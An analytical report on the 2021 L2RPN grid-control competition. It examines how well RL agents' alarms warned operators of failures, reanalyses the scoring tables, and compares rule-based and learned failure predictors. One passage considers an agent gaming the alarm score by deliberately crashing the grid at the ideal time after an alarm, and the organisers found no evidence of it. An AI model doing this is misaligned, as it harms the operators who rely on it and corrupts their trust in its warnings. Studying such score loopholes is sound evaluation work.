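| Place | Team | Final score | Operational score | Alarm score | Failures without a valid alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 | At most 3 |
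| 2 | SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 | At most 5 |
| 3 | Maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 | At most 5 |
| 4 | IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 | At most 7 |
| 5 | lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 | At most 8 |

These five entries would have ranked in the same order on the operational score alone, but the alarm score widened the gaps between them. It accounted for 6.2 of the 9.8 points between first and second place.

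Ignoring alarms would also have lost points. If Xd_silly had completed the same 16 weeks without sending any, its alarm score would have been zero and its final score 41.9, which would have put it third. This supports the organisers' conclusion that entrants had enough incentive to work on their alarms. The organisers also say that the results validate their framework for modelling and evaluating trust. That is a much larger claim, and the leaderboard can't establish it because the value of good alarms in points isn't evidence that the points measured trust.

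The alarm score also depends on more than warning, because a completed week earns 100 points without any alarm. Maze-rl planned ahead with a tree search, which also helped it identify critical situations for its alarms, but it scored slightly lower than the greedy SupremaciaChina. Without knowing how many weeks Maze-rl completed, we can't tell whether it warned less well or failed more often.

RTE's *External Contributions*, a list of entrants' published code, confirms the first four places. It also lists lujixiang as third in both tracks of the 2020 competition. The leaderboard is probably for the open league, whose test took place in mid-October, when the organisers announced the results. The lowest computation-time rank among the five teams is 17th, so at least 17 entries must have received a score. The organisers do not seem to have published separate results for the new entrants' league.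 L2RPN links to leaderboards for 2020 but to none for either 2021 league.

### The failures week by week

Marot and colleagues list every scenario that at least one of the two best agents failed. The table below shows the alarm that scored best or, where none was valid, the one that came closest. The numbers are time steps from the start of the week.

| Scenario | Xd_silly failed at | Its best alarm | Score | SupremaciaChina failed at | Its best alarm | Score |
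|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dec12_1 | 66 | 64 (2 before) | −200 | 66 | 64 (2 before) | −200 |
| dec12_2 | 710 | 701 (9 before) | 56 | 709 | 701 (8 before) | 64 |
| feb40_1 | 22 | 20 (2 before) | −200 | 23 | 20 (3 before) | 24 |
| jan28_1 | 1,997 | 1,993 (4 before) | 42.7 | 790 | 775 (15 before) | −200 |
| jan28_2 | 678 | 671 (7 before) | 66.7 | 668 | 659 (9 before) | 56 |
| jun01_1 | 953 | 946 (7 before) | 100 | Completed | – | 100 |
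| mar07_1 | Completed | – | 100 | 1,700 | 1,698 (2 before) | −200 |
| nov34_1 | 1,282 | 1,274 (8 before) | 64 | 1,267 | 1,265 (2 before) | −200 |
| nov34_2 | 163 | 161 (2 before) | −200 | 1,656 | 1,652 (4 before) | 42.7 |

Both agents completed the remaining 15 weeks. Xd_silly therefore either completed the week or gave a valid warning in 21 of 24 scenarios, and SupremaciaChina did so in 20. Marot and colleagues call this good reliability. An operator might want better, since Xd_silly failed without a valid warning in one week out of eight and SupremaciaChina in one out of six.

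The two agents look more alike in the seven weeks that both failed, since each warned validly in four of them. Xd_silly warned before more of its failures overall because of the two weeks that only one agent failed. In jun01_1, Xd_silly failed but lost no alarm points, because it sent the only perfect alarm in the table. In mar07_1, SupremaciaChina failed and its alarm came five minutes too late. Xd_silly's total alarm score is 343 points higher, and mar07_1 accounts for 300 of those points.

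### The table does not match the leaderboard

The average alarm scores follow directly from the table:

Xd_silly: (16 × 100 + 329.4 − 3 × 200) / 24 = 55.4

SupremaciaChina: (16 × 100 + 186.7 − 4 × 200) / 24 = 41.1

Xd_silly's scores for valid alarms add up to 329.4 and SupremaciaChina's to 186.7, but their leaderboard scores are 51.94 and 31.17. Over 24 weeks, Xd_silly's leaderboard total is about 83 points short and SupremaciaChina's about 239. Marot and colleagues do not explain the difference.

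A different formula is unlikely to be the reason. Under the quadratic rule that fits the table, every possible weekly score is a multiple of 4/3, including 100 and −200, so an average over 24 weeks must be a multiple of 1/18. All five alarm scores on the leaderboard match a multiple of 1/18 rounded to two decimals. For example, 51.94 is 935/18 and 31.17 is 561/18. Only 18 in 100 two-decimal numbers match one, so the chance that five unrelated numbers all would is about 1 in 5,000.

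The leaderboard and the table therefore almost certainly apply the same scoring rule to different outcomes. The organisers may have run the agents again for their analysis, and a second run could differ, for example if the opponent attacked different lines. SupremaciaChina's missing 239 points are about what it would lose if one of its four valid alarms had not counted. Xd_silly's smaller gap could come from a few alarms at less favourable times.

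With the averages from the table, Xd_silly's final score would be 58.5 and SupremaciaChina's 50.6, so the winner would still be clearly ahead. But SupremaciaChina's score would change by three points, which is more than its official lead of 0.8 over Maze-rl. The warned-failure rates of 63% and 50% also come from the table and may have been different in the official test.

### Survival after the alarm

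In three of the seven weeks that both agents failed, their best alarms came at the same time step (20, 64 and 701). Two agents with different alarm methods would rarely pick the same five-minute step by coincidence. Every entrant faced attacks at the same times, so both agents were probably reacting to the same attack or to an overload that followed it.

The score then depended on when the agent failed after the alarm. In feb40_1, both agents sent an alarm at step 20. Xd_silly failed at step 22 and received −200 points, while SupremaciaChina failed at step 23 and received 24. SupremaciaChina scored higher because it kept the grid running five minutes longer, not because its alarm showed more foresight. In dec12_2, failing sooner helped. Both agents sent their best alarm at step 701, and SupremaciaChina got more points for it because it failed five minutes earlier, closer to the ideal time.

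In six of the seven missed failures, the agents raised an alarm two steps before the end. The organisers note that these failures often came right after a strong attack. To warn earlier, the agents would need to simulate the loss of a line before the opponent attacks it, as some of the organisers' simpler test agents did.

The three failures that Xd_silly missed all came within the first 14 hours of a week, and it gave a valid warning of all five later failures. A lack of budget probably wasn't the cause, at least in feb40_1, where the agent failed after less than two hours. The pattern may be a coincidence, given how few failures there are.

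### Good timing and good luck

The organisers single out the weeks dec12_2 and jan28_2 as the best tests of anticipation. In both weeks the failure came late in an attack, so the agents had time to judge how the situation would develop. Both agents sent their last alarm seven to nine steps before the failure, close to the ideal seven. This seems to suggest that they could predict a failure more than half an hour ahead.

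Marot and colleagues qualify that reading, noting that the agents had run out of budget and would probably have sent another alarm if they could. The organisers say the agents "luckily" ran out at the right time. These two weeks provide four of the nine valid alarms in the table, so the doubt affects much of the evidence for good timing.

Luck affected how the alarms looked more than it affected the score. Because only the best alarm counts, another one could not have lowered the score. In dec12_2, it could even have helped Xd_silly, which sent an alarm at step 701. Another alarm three steps later, six steps before the failure, would have raised its score from 56 to at least 64. But identifying the right moment was not what made the agents stop sending alarms. An operator who received three alarms in a row would not have known that the last one was the accurate one.

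The two agents' alarms fit poorly with another suggestion from the organisers, that alarms three to seven steps ahead might reflect how far an agent plans. Xd_silly planned up to four steps ahead, yet four of its five valid alarms came seven to nine steps before the failure. SupremaciaChina had no planning horizon, and its valid alarms came three, four, eight and nine steps before. An overload that an agent can't solve is a sign that the grid is in danger, but how long the grid then lasts depends on which line trips, where the power goes next and what moves the agent still has.

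An agent that had sent an alarm and expected to fail anyway could cheat by bringing the grid down 35 minutes after the alarm to collect the maximum score. Marot and colleagues looked for signs of this in the failed weeks and found none. This is not surprising, because both agents chose actions to relieve overloads and neither appears to have had a mechanism for timing a failure. An agent trained directly on the combined score would be a harder test.

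### One right area in nine

The scores also show how often the agents located the problem, because an alarm earned the full score for its timing only if it named the right area and no other. The table compares the possible scores with those the nine valid alarms received.

| Steps before the failure | Right area | Wrong area, or several | Scores received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 24 | 24 (SupremaciaChina, feb40_1) |
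| 4 | 64 | 42.7 | 42.7 (Xd_silly, jan28_1) and 42.7 (SupremaciaChina, nov34_2) |
| 7 | 100 | 66.7 | 66.7 (Xd_silly, jan28_2) and 100 (Xd_silly, jun01_1) |
| 8 | 96 | 64 | 64 (Xd_silly, nov34_1) and 64 (SupremaciaChina, dec12_2) |
| 9 | 84 | 56 | 56 (Xd_silly, dec12_2) and 56 (SupremaciaChina, jan28_2) |

Only Xd_silly's alarm in jun01_1 earned the full score. The other eight alarms were for the wrong area or for more than one, and SupremaciaChina never got the bonus.

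One possible reason is that the agent tries to relieve the overload by switching, and half an hour of this may move the overload to another part of the grid before the first line trips. The location given in its alarm could then be wrong.

Entrants also had little to gain from naming the area more accurately. If all eight alarms had named the right area and nothing else, Xd_silly's final score would have risen by about 1.4 points and SupremaciaChina's by about 1.2. Either would have gained more from one more valid alarm.

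In the organisers' model of trust, an agent's credibility depends on naming the right time and place. The organisers conclude that both agents were mostly not credible because they were not selective enough about either. The criticism seems fair for the area. In most of these cases, an operator who searched only the area an agent named would have searched the wrong part of the grid or at least two thirds of it.

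### How the agents used their attention budgets

Xd_silly sent fewer alarms than SupremaciaChina and rarely ran out of budget:

| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average attention budget, out of 3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Time with less than one alarm available | 1.5% | 10% |

Over a full week, these rates come to about 4.4 alarms for Xd_silly and 5.5 for SupremaciaChina. Despite this small difference, SupremaciaChina was unable to send an alarm for about 17 hours a week, compared with about two and a half hours for Xd_silly.

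The agents differed more in how closely together they sent their alarms. An alarm lowers a full budget by 1 point, and the budget then recovers steadily over 16 hours, so it averages half a point below full during that time. If both agents had always let the budget recover before the next alarm, their average budgets would have been about 2.7, even allowing for a start below the cap. Their averages of 2.5 and 2.2 show that both often sent alarms close together, especially SupremaciaChina. An agent that sends another alarm every 25 minutes while an overload persists would be expected to do this.

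Marot and colleagues think Xd_silly's low alarm use may show a better assessment of its own capabilities. It also made fewer moves on the grid than the other entry, 23.5 a week against 26.5, with a maximum of 38 against 64. A simpler explanation is that an agent that can plan four moves will solve some overloads that a greedy agent cannot, so it has less to warn about. Low alarm use may therefore reflect skill at running the grid as much as knowledge of the agent's own limits.

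A lack of budget clearly prevented a valid warning in only one of the seven missed failures, SupremaciaChina's in jan28_1. The organisers still judge both agents limited on intimacy, the part of their trust model that the budget represents, because neither took enough account of the budget when sending alarms. They conclude that the agents "cannot yet be considered trustworthy enough".

### A week in January

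Both agents come under pressure at the same time in scenario jan28_1. The week seems to start at midnight on 4 January. That would put SupremaciaChina's failure at step 790 at 17:50 on 6 January, which fits the organisers' statement that it had difficulties in the early evening of that day.

The agents already differed at the start of the week, when SupremaciaChina sent two alarms and Xd_silly sent one. Marot and colleagues count the single alarm in Xd_silly's favour, since a second risks demanding too much of the operator.

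On 6 January, SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm at about 16:35 and ran out of budget. It then made a long series of moves that took the grid far from its reference topology, the normal arrangement of lines and substations. A chart in Marot's slides shows six changed substations. An agent can change only one substation per time step, so this took at least six steps. The organisers think these moves show the weakness of a greedy agent, which can choose a reasonable action at every step without heading towards a solution.

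The grid failed 75 minutes after the alarm, too late for the alarm to count. SupremaciaChina had been right that the grid was in trouble, and an operator might well have welcomed the extra time. If SupremaciaChina had one more alarm left, its rule would have let it send that alarm at 17:00, 50 minutes before the failure. This would have earned at least 42.7 points instead of −200 and added about three points to its final score.

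Xd_silly survived the same evening with a sequence of four actions, the longest its search could plan, and the organisers call this sequence "somehow smart". The two agents may have lost different lines, so the comparison is not quite exact. Xd_silly then kept the grid running for another four days, sending some alarms during attacks and some outside them.

It failed at about 22:25 on 10 January, 95 minutes before the end of the week. This time the agent still had budget left, and it had sent an alarm at 22:05. Marot and colleagues describe this as good behaviour in an assistant, because the alarm would have prompted an operator to take over before a major event. But the operator would have had 20 minutes instead of the ideal 35, and the alarm had not singled out the area where the cascade would begin.

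## Can simple rules or separate models predict when an agent will fail?

The two best entries based their alarms largely on rules, and both missed a good share of their failures. To test how well rules can predict failure, Marot and colleagues wrote two of their own. They separated sending alarms from operating the grid so that they could pair the same alarm rule with different agents.

Their first rule sends an alarm for every area that contains an overload, but only when a line is out of service, whether from an attack or for maintenance.

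The second rule also simulates the loss of each line that the opponent could attack and checks the resulting flows. If the flow on any line would exceed a set threshold, and the rule has not sent an alarm recently, it sends one for the areas concerned. Marot and colleagues don't give the threshold or the minimum gap between alarms.

They paired each rule with a passive agent, which does nothing, and with an expert agent, which simulates many possible actions and picks a good one. The 24 test scenarios each lasted a month instead of a week. Every run ended in failure, so each pairing had 24 failures to warn of:

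| Alarm rule | Passive agent | Expert agent |
|---|---|---|
| A line is out and there is an overload | 14 warned failures (58%) | 10 (42%) |
| The same, plus simulated line losses | 21 (88%) | 13 (54%) |

The second rule helped the passive agent a lot. For the expert agent it added only three successes in 24, which could be chance. The expert agent's 54% is between the 50% and 63% of the two best competition entries, but their failures were probably of different kinds, because those entries completed most of their weeks while the expert agent completed none of its months.

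Marot and colleagues counted the failures that followed a valid alarm, but not the alarms that weren't followed by a failure. We therefore know what share of failures each pairing warned about, but not what share of its alarms preceded a failure.

### Why a better agent is harder to warn about

When one line is out and another is overloaded, the passive agent does nothing to relieve the overload, and Marot and colleagues consider failure inevitable. The expert agent may well fix the same overload, but the rule still sends an alarm.

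Suppose this situation would arise 20 times in a month. The passive agent fails the first time, so the rule's first warning is correct. If another agent handles the situation 19 times and fails on the 20th, the rule gives 19 false warnings before a correct one. Its precision falls from 100% to 5% only because the second agent is better.

False alarms also use up the attention budget. The first rule, as published, has no minimum gap between alarms, so a ten-minute overload could trigger three alarms and empty a full budget. The agent would then often have only one alarm available for the next attack.

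The expert agent's failures are also harder to foresee. It already handles the simple problems, so its remaining failures are complicated ones and sudden collapses right after an attack. Marot and colleagues designed the second rule for the sudden collapses, but it simulates only the loss of the line, not the agent's response. This doesn't matter for the passive agent, which never responds. But the rule can't distinguish attacks the expert agent would survive from those it wouldn't, which is probably one reason the rule helped less with that agent.

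The second rule also can't predict when an attack will come. At one attack a day, the chance that one begins in any given 45 minutes is only about 3%, so an alarm about a possible attack will usually be false even if the danger is real. Given this, the passive agent's 21 warned failures are a surprisingly good result, probably because the rule also detects overloads early. As demand rises, the simulated flows with one line missing pass the threshold before the real flows do.

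Marot and colleagues conclude that rules are not enough for an agent that takes complex actions, and they recommend learning the alarm from data. They did not test a learned alarm in this experiment.

### Forty thousand failures

Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues took up that suggestion with far more data in *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization* (2024). They used the environment from the series' 2022 competition, which has the full 118-substation grid and an electricity mix imagined for 2050. They ran three agents on 1,662 week-long scenarios, ten times each with different random events.

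One agent did nothing. The "Senior" agent rearranged substations whenever a line reached 95% of its limit. The "Topology" agent extended the Senior agent and began to look for a better overall arrangement at 85%. None of the three changed generator output. In total, they failed in 39,635 of 49,860 runs.

To sort these failures, Lehna and colleagues compared the grid one step before each failure with the same grid at the start of the week. They condensed the differences into six variables and used a clustering algorithm, which puts similar cases together. It produced five groups, which they named after their most distinctive feature:

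| Type of failure | Passive agent | Senior agent | Topology agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed topology (many rearranged substations) | 1,573 (10%) | 7,191 (61%) | 6,676 (58%) |
| Disconnected lines | 9,225 (56%) | 1,360 (12%) | 1,424 (12%) |
| Decreased consumption | 4,345 (26%) | 2,239 (19%) | 2,508 (22%) |
| Increased flow on lines | 1,153 (7%) | 784 (7%) | 752 (7%) |
| Increased generation | 178 (1%) | 121 (1%) | 106 (1%) |
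| All failures | 16,474 | 11,695 | 11,466 |
| Share of runs that failed | 99% | 70% | 69% |

The table supports the explanation that Marot and colleagues gave for their results. The two active agents had about 85% fewer disconnected-line failures, which a simple rule detects most easily. Most of their failures came after they had rearranged several substations.

The rearranging may not have caused the failures. Runs in the changed-topology group lasted longest, with a median of 496 steps (about 41 hours), so the agents had more time to make changes. The group names are also imprecise. The algorithm put 1,573 of the passive agent's failures in the changed-topology group, even though that agent can't rearrange a substation.

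The opponent's attacks on line 93, between substations 21 and 22, caused a tenth of all the failures. When the line was cut, the lines around it overloaded and the grid failed in fewer than three steps. Lehna and colleagues call this a design error in the environment, because no action available to the agents could prevent it. The attacks caused 1,367 failures for the passive agent, 1,312 for the Senior agent and 1,378 for the Topology agent. The Topology agent failed less often overall, so these attacks made up 12% of its failures, compared with 8% for the passive agent. Under the 2021 rules, an alarm sent after such an attack would always come too late.

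### Predicting a failure from the state of the grid

Lehna and colleagues then trained models to predict from a single observation whether the grid would survive or would fail in five, three or one time steps. Half of their 189,563 observations were survivals, taken when at least one line was heavily loaded. The other half was split evenly among the three failure times.

Lehna and colleagues compared five types of model. The best was LightGBM, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It chose the right class in 82% of cases. Its binary accuracy, which measures only how well it distinguished survival from failure, was 87%. It was also 87% on a separate set of scenarios that RTE had prepared for validating entries in the 2022 competition.

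The three horizons correspond to 25, 15 and 5 minutes. In the 2021 competition, an alarm 25 or 15 minutes before a failure would have been valid, but one 5 minutes before would have come too late. A third of the failures in the data were at the 5-minute horizon, so predicting them correctly would not have produced a valid alarm.

The study did not test the early part of the 2021 window. It has no class for failures 7 to 11 steps ahead, although seven steps was the ideal time for a warning and 11 was the limit. An observation could count as a survival if the grid failed six steps later. A model trained on these labels might learn not to warn when the 2021 rules gave the most points for a warning.

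The model's predictions were least certain at the longest horizon, where it gave survival an average probability of 38% for observations five steps before a failure. Lehna and colleagues point out that such a state can look much like one the agent survives, since a sudden attack can bring the grid down quickly.

Sixteen of the 30 inputs that mattered most to the learned model recorded how long a particular line had been overloaded. It therefore relied heavily on the same evidence as the organisers' first rule, but it could also combine that evidence with other details, such as the time of day and the output of each generator.

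### What 87% accuracy means when failures are rare

Lehna and colleagues do not report how often the model was wrong about survivals and how often about failures, but their other figures allow an estimate. Let s be the share of survivals it classified correctly, and f the average share for the three failure classes. Survivals make up half the data, so the overall accuracy gives

0.5s + 0.5f = 0.82

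They also report a "balanced accuracy" of 76%, which gives each of the four classes equal weight:

(s + 3f) / 4 = 0.76

The solution is s = 0.94 and f = 0.70, so the model correctly classified about 94% of survivals and assigned about 70% of failures to the right horizon. Its binary accuracy of 87% implies that it classified about 80% of failures as failures at any horizon. These estimates assume that the test data had the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, and rounding could shift them by up to about 3.5 percentage points.

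An error rate of 6% on survivals seems low, and in the test data it was, because half of the cases were failures. On a real grid, or even in a full simulated week, nearly every moment is a survival. The next table applies the same two rates, 94% and 80%, to different mixes:

| Share of moments shortly before a failure | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of never warning | Share of warnings that are correct |
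|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test data | 87% | 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 93% | 90% | 60% |
| 1% | 94% | 99% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 99.9% | 1.3% |

As failures become rarer, the model's accuracy goes up but its warnings become less useful. When failures are rare enough, a program that never warns is more accurate than the model, although it misses every failure.

The lower rows are the realistic ones. In Lehna and colleagues' data, failed runs lasted 540 steps on average and completed runs lasted 2,016, so only about one step in 200 fell within 25 minutes of a failure. For Xd_silly, it was about one in 950.

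The model would probably do better than the table suggests if it ran all week. Lehna and colleagues chose survivals from moments of high load, which are the hardest to tell from failures, and quiet hours should produce fewer false warnings. Requiring a higher probability before the model sends a warning could also reduce false warnings, but the model would miss more failures. The gap is still large, because at a 6% error rate, a model that checked the grid at every step would produce 17 false warnings a day, while the 2021 budget grew by only 1.5 alarms a day.

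Control rooms already have too many alarms. At the Portuguese distribution company E-REDES, up to 200 alarm messages can arrive in a minute, and only about 10% of the company's 8.6 million historical records were relevant (Bessa, 2025, *Building smarter grids with AI*).

### Predictors from 2025 and 2026

Some newer studies report measures better suited to rare events. *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids* (2026) uses a graph neural network, which represents the grid as points joined by lines and passes information between neighbours. On a 24-bus test grid, where only about 2.5% of the line cases were positive, its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.868. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both the share of warnings that are correct and the share of events the model catches. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a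 simpler neural network scored 0.494. On the 118-bus grid, the graph network scored 0.991. The model predicts how a cascade spreads when no agent is trying to stop it.

Another useful way to report results is to fix the share of missed cases and count the false alarms. *Enhancing congestion forecast for TSOs* (Kop, Artoisenet and colleagues, 2026) does this for forecasts of overloaded lines at TenneT, the Dutch high-voltage grid operator. With missed cases held at 10%, accounting for forecast uncertainty reduced false alarms by 47%. A test of an alarm model could use the same method, but the 47% figure doesn't apply to agent failures, because an overload is only the start of the problem for an agent.

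Lehna and colleagues suggested graph neural networks as the next step for their predictor. AI4REALNET, the European research project that helped fund their study, has since followed this up. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report for the year to September 2025, lists graph neural networks for "improved failure prediction" among the project's results but gives no figures. As of May 2026, the project's publication list on CORDIS includes the 2024 study but no title that refers to a graph-based successor, so there is no published figure to compare with the 87%.

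Other recent models predict the effects of a particular action, which the organisers' second rule could not do. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a graph network to estimate the highest line loading one step after each possible action, and steers the agent towards the safer ones. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) looks several steps further ahead by feeding each predicted state back into its network. The network takes the state of the grid and the chosen remedy, and predicts the loading of each line, which lines will trip and whether the run will end. Such a model could estimate whether an agent's planned response to an attack would work, if someone knows the plan.

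### An agent's own report and an outside prediction

An alarm can come from the agent's own decision process or from a separate rule or model that monitors the grid. Xd_silly's alarm depended on the agent's failure to find a remedy, so a better search would have changed the alarms even with the same alarm rule. The organisers' two rules and Lehna and colleagues' model are separate from the agent, and they use the state of the grid but not the plans the agent considered or rejected.

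The outside model's inputs included which of the three agents was running, and this ranked 17th in importance. It makes sense that this would help, since the same overload can be fatal for the passive agent and routine for the Topology agent. But it also limits the model to agents whose failures it was trained on. If the developers improve an agent, its old failures may no longer be a good guide, and they have to collect new ones. This takes longer for a better agent because it fails less often. The Topology agent failed in 69% of its runs, so collecting 10,000 failures took about 14,500 simulated weeks. At Xd_silly's rate of one failure every three weeks, it would take 30,000 weeks.

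A separate model also has advantages. An agent that overlooks a problem when choosing an action is likely to overlook it again when judging that action, while a separate model may have learned from earlier cases that such situations end badly. Others can also test a separate model on its own and replace it without changing the agent. Bessa's *AINETUS*, a 2026 presentation of the open-source software that grew out of AI4REALNET, lists failure prediction and uncertainty modelling as "alarm functions", apart from the agents. LF Energy's *AINETUS*, from the software's host, describes uncertainty estimates as a core component, included so that operators can see how certain a recommendation is.

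Some researchers instead have the agent estimate its own uncertainty. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), an agent for local distribution grids proposes an action and scores its "epistemic" uncertainty, the part that comes from a lack of relevant experience. The researchers set a threshold for this score using data not used in training. When the agent's choice appears unreliable, a conventional optimisation program takes over. The agent hands control to a program rather than a person, but the trigger is close to what the 2021 organisers meant by low confidence.

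AI4REALNET has also worked on this kind of uncertainty. According to CORDIS, its methods include evidential networks, which estimate how much evidence supports a prediction, and conformal prediction, which uses errors on earlier data to set a range that should contain the right answer a chosen share of the time.

An alarm for the operator needs an estimate of whether the agent's best available action will be good enough. Even a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not provide this. An agent trained on the 2022 grid could have encountered the loss of line 93 hundreds of times and have little uncertainty left about what happens next, yet the grid would still fail within 15 minutes. Conversely, an unfamiliar pattern of demand on a quiet night could produce high uncertainty without any danger.

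Some agents already calculate something close to this without reporting it. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that takes its ten most promising actions and simulates each one with each line removed in turn, except line 93. It normally chooses the action with the lowest worst-case loading. If all of these simulations end in an overload, the agent drops the check and chooses the action that looks best with the grid intact. The simulations have then shown that none of the ten actions would protect the grid against the loss of a line, and the agent could report this to an operator without further simulation.

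## Does the alarm score show that an agent knows when it needs help?

Besides the warned-failure rate, alarm precision and calibration help to show whether the alarm score measures how well an agent recognises its limits. Alarm precision is the share of an agent's alarms that came before a failure and within the valid window. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities of failure match how often the grid fails. When a well-calibrated agent puts the risk of failure at 30%, the grid fails about 30% of the time.

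Marot and colleagues report only the warned-failure rate. The figures below for precision, chance, statistical uncertainty and the gains from deliberate failure are new calculations from the published results and code.

### Credit for weeks without a failure

Every completed week earns 100 alarm points, so an agent can get a good alarm score without sending any alarms. An agent that sent no alarms but completed 20 of the 24 weeks would average (20 × 100 − 4 × 200) / 24 = 50, far above SupremaciaChina's 31.17 and just below Xd_silly's 51.94. With 21 completed weeks it would average 62.5 and beat both, although an operator would get no warning of its three failures.

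An agent may be able to complete some weeks without skill. In *0 Score Issue*, a post on the forum of an earlier competition, djmax008 (2020) asked why an agent had scored zero after completing a whole scenario. Benjamin Donnot, one of the organisers, replied that an agent that did nothing would have completed it too. The 2021 operational score kept this adjustment for easy weeks, but the alarm score had no such adjustment.

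The organisers answer that avoiding a failure should always be favoured. This is a reasonable incentive, because if completed weeks earned nothing, an agent could gain by failing with a good warning. But the rule can still be a poor measure of whether an agent knows when it needs help. The organisers could have kept it for the ranking and also published the average alarm score for failed weeks alone. On that scale a silent agent gets −200 however well it runs the grid, whereas in the published table Xd_silly has −34 and SupremaciaChina has −77.

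Even this average would depend partly on skill, since a better agent fails in harder situations. Researchers who study classifiers that can decline to answer have the same problem. One of their measures subtracts the best score possible from any confidence ranking from the classifier's own score, which should remove the effect of the classifier's accuracy. According to *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), several studies have found that accuracy still affects this measure.

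Another approach is to choose tasks that the agent could complete with help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took coding and database tasks that leading models could mostly solve, removed three to five necessary facts from each, and let the models ask a simulated person for them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts, but only 39% when it had to work out what to ask. The difference mainly reflects how well the model asked for help.

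For the grid, this would require weeks in which an agent fails alone but someone could prevent the failure by stepping in after a warning. Marot and colleagues don't report which of the 24 weeks meet this condition.

### Most alarms came to nothing

The published alarm rates and failure times are enough for an estimate of precision:

| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated days before failure or completion | 132 | 136 |
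| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Alarms sent | About 83 | About 106 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 | 4 |
| Precision | 6% | 4% |
| Alarms for each failure validly warned of | 17 | 27 |

These estimates count one valid alarm per failure, because Marot and colleagues list only the best one. The agents may have sent others in the same window. Their minimum gaps between alarms allowed at most three alarms per window for Xd_silly and two for SupremaciaChina, so their precision was at most 18% and 8%, respectively.

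The definition is also strict about timing. All of the two agents' 16 failures came within 75 minutes after an alarm. Even if all of those alarms counted as correct, precision would be only about 10% for Xd_silly and 8% for SupremaciaChina.

False alarms cost these agents attention budget but no points. Trinh and colleagues use a measure that does penalise them, called Ask-F1. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and recall corresponds here to the warned-failure rate:

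F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so an agent can't get a good result by asking about everything. In the paper's example, an agent that finds 80% of the missing facts but needs 50 questions gets only 14.5%. The same formula gives Xd_silly 11% and SupremaciaChina 7%.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the grid agents, because they have to warn of a failure that may not happen, whereas in HiL-Bench a fact is either missing or not. Some of Xd_silly's false alarms may have come when the grid was close to failing and survived only because demand fell or the attack ended.

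Research on epilepsy warning devices offers a close parallel. Costa, Teixeira and Pinto (2024), in *Comparison between epileptic seizure prediction and forecasting based on machine learning*, note that some false alarms occur when the brain is highly susceptible to a seizure but doesn't fully develop one. They still consider these alarms harmful, because repeated false alarms cause stress, and patients get used to them and lose confidence in the device.

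Low precision can also be a sensible choice when failures are expensive. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that an agent minimises expected cost if it hands a decision to a person whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of an error. If an operator could prevent every failure after a valid alarm, Xd_silly's alarms would be worth sending as long as a failure cost more than 17 times as much as checking an alarm, and SupremaciaChina's as long as it cost more than 27 times as much. A blackout could easily cost more than 27 times as much as half an hour of an operator's time.

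When an agent raised an alarm but didn't fail, the organisers could use the simulator to check whether the alarm was justified. They would restart the grid from the moment of the alarm and run the same agent 100 times with different random attacks. If the agent failed in 40 of those runs, the alarm was reasonable even though the agent got through the original week, whereas an alarm followed by no failures in any run was probably a mistake. This would require the agent's code and the saved state of the grid at each alarm.

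### How much better than chance?

Seizure researchers have learned to account for chance when they score predictions. *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* explains that if seizures are frequent and the prediction window is long, even an arbitrary algorithm can appear to predict nearly all of them. In 2008 Snyder and colleagues therefore proposed taking the share of seizures an algorithm catches and subtracting the share a chance predictor would catch with the same total time under warning. In *Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy*, the chance predictor also has to follow the same rules for how long a warning lasts.

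In the 2021 competition, an alarm earned points if it was raised in any of nine time steps before a failure. Random alarms at Xd_silly's rate would have caught 9 × 0.63 / 288 = 2.0% of failures, and at SupremaciaChina's rate 2.4%. The two entries actually caught 63% and 50%, respectively.

*Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction* has a formula for testing such a difference. If chance catches each event with probability ρ, the probability that it catches at least n out of N is

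p = 1 − Σ C(N, k) ρᵏ (1 − ρ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to n − 1

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k events from N. Random alarms would have matched Xd_silly's five out of eight about once in 6 million attempts, and SupremaciaChina's four out of eight about once in 44,000.

The agents were therefore not guessing, but random alarms are a very weak baseline because they ignore the grid. A stronger baseline is an agent that knows only whether an attack is under way and sends its alarms at random times during attacks. If attacks came once a day and lasted four hours, as in 2020, and the whole warning window fell within an attack, this agent would catch 12% of failures if it sent alarms as often as Xd_silly and 15% if it sent them as often as SupremaciaChina. It would match Xd_silly's result about once in 1,100 attempts and SupremaciaChina's about once in 50. Knowing when an attack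 is under way would account for much of the agents' apparent skill.

A rule that warns of any visible overload would be an even fairer comparison. The organisers' first rule is close to this, but it achieved its 42% with their expert agent, which doesn't show how it would do on the entries' own failures.

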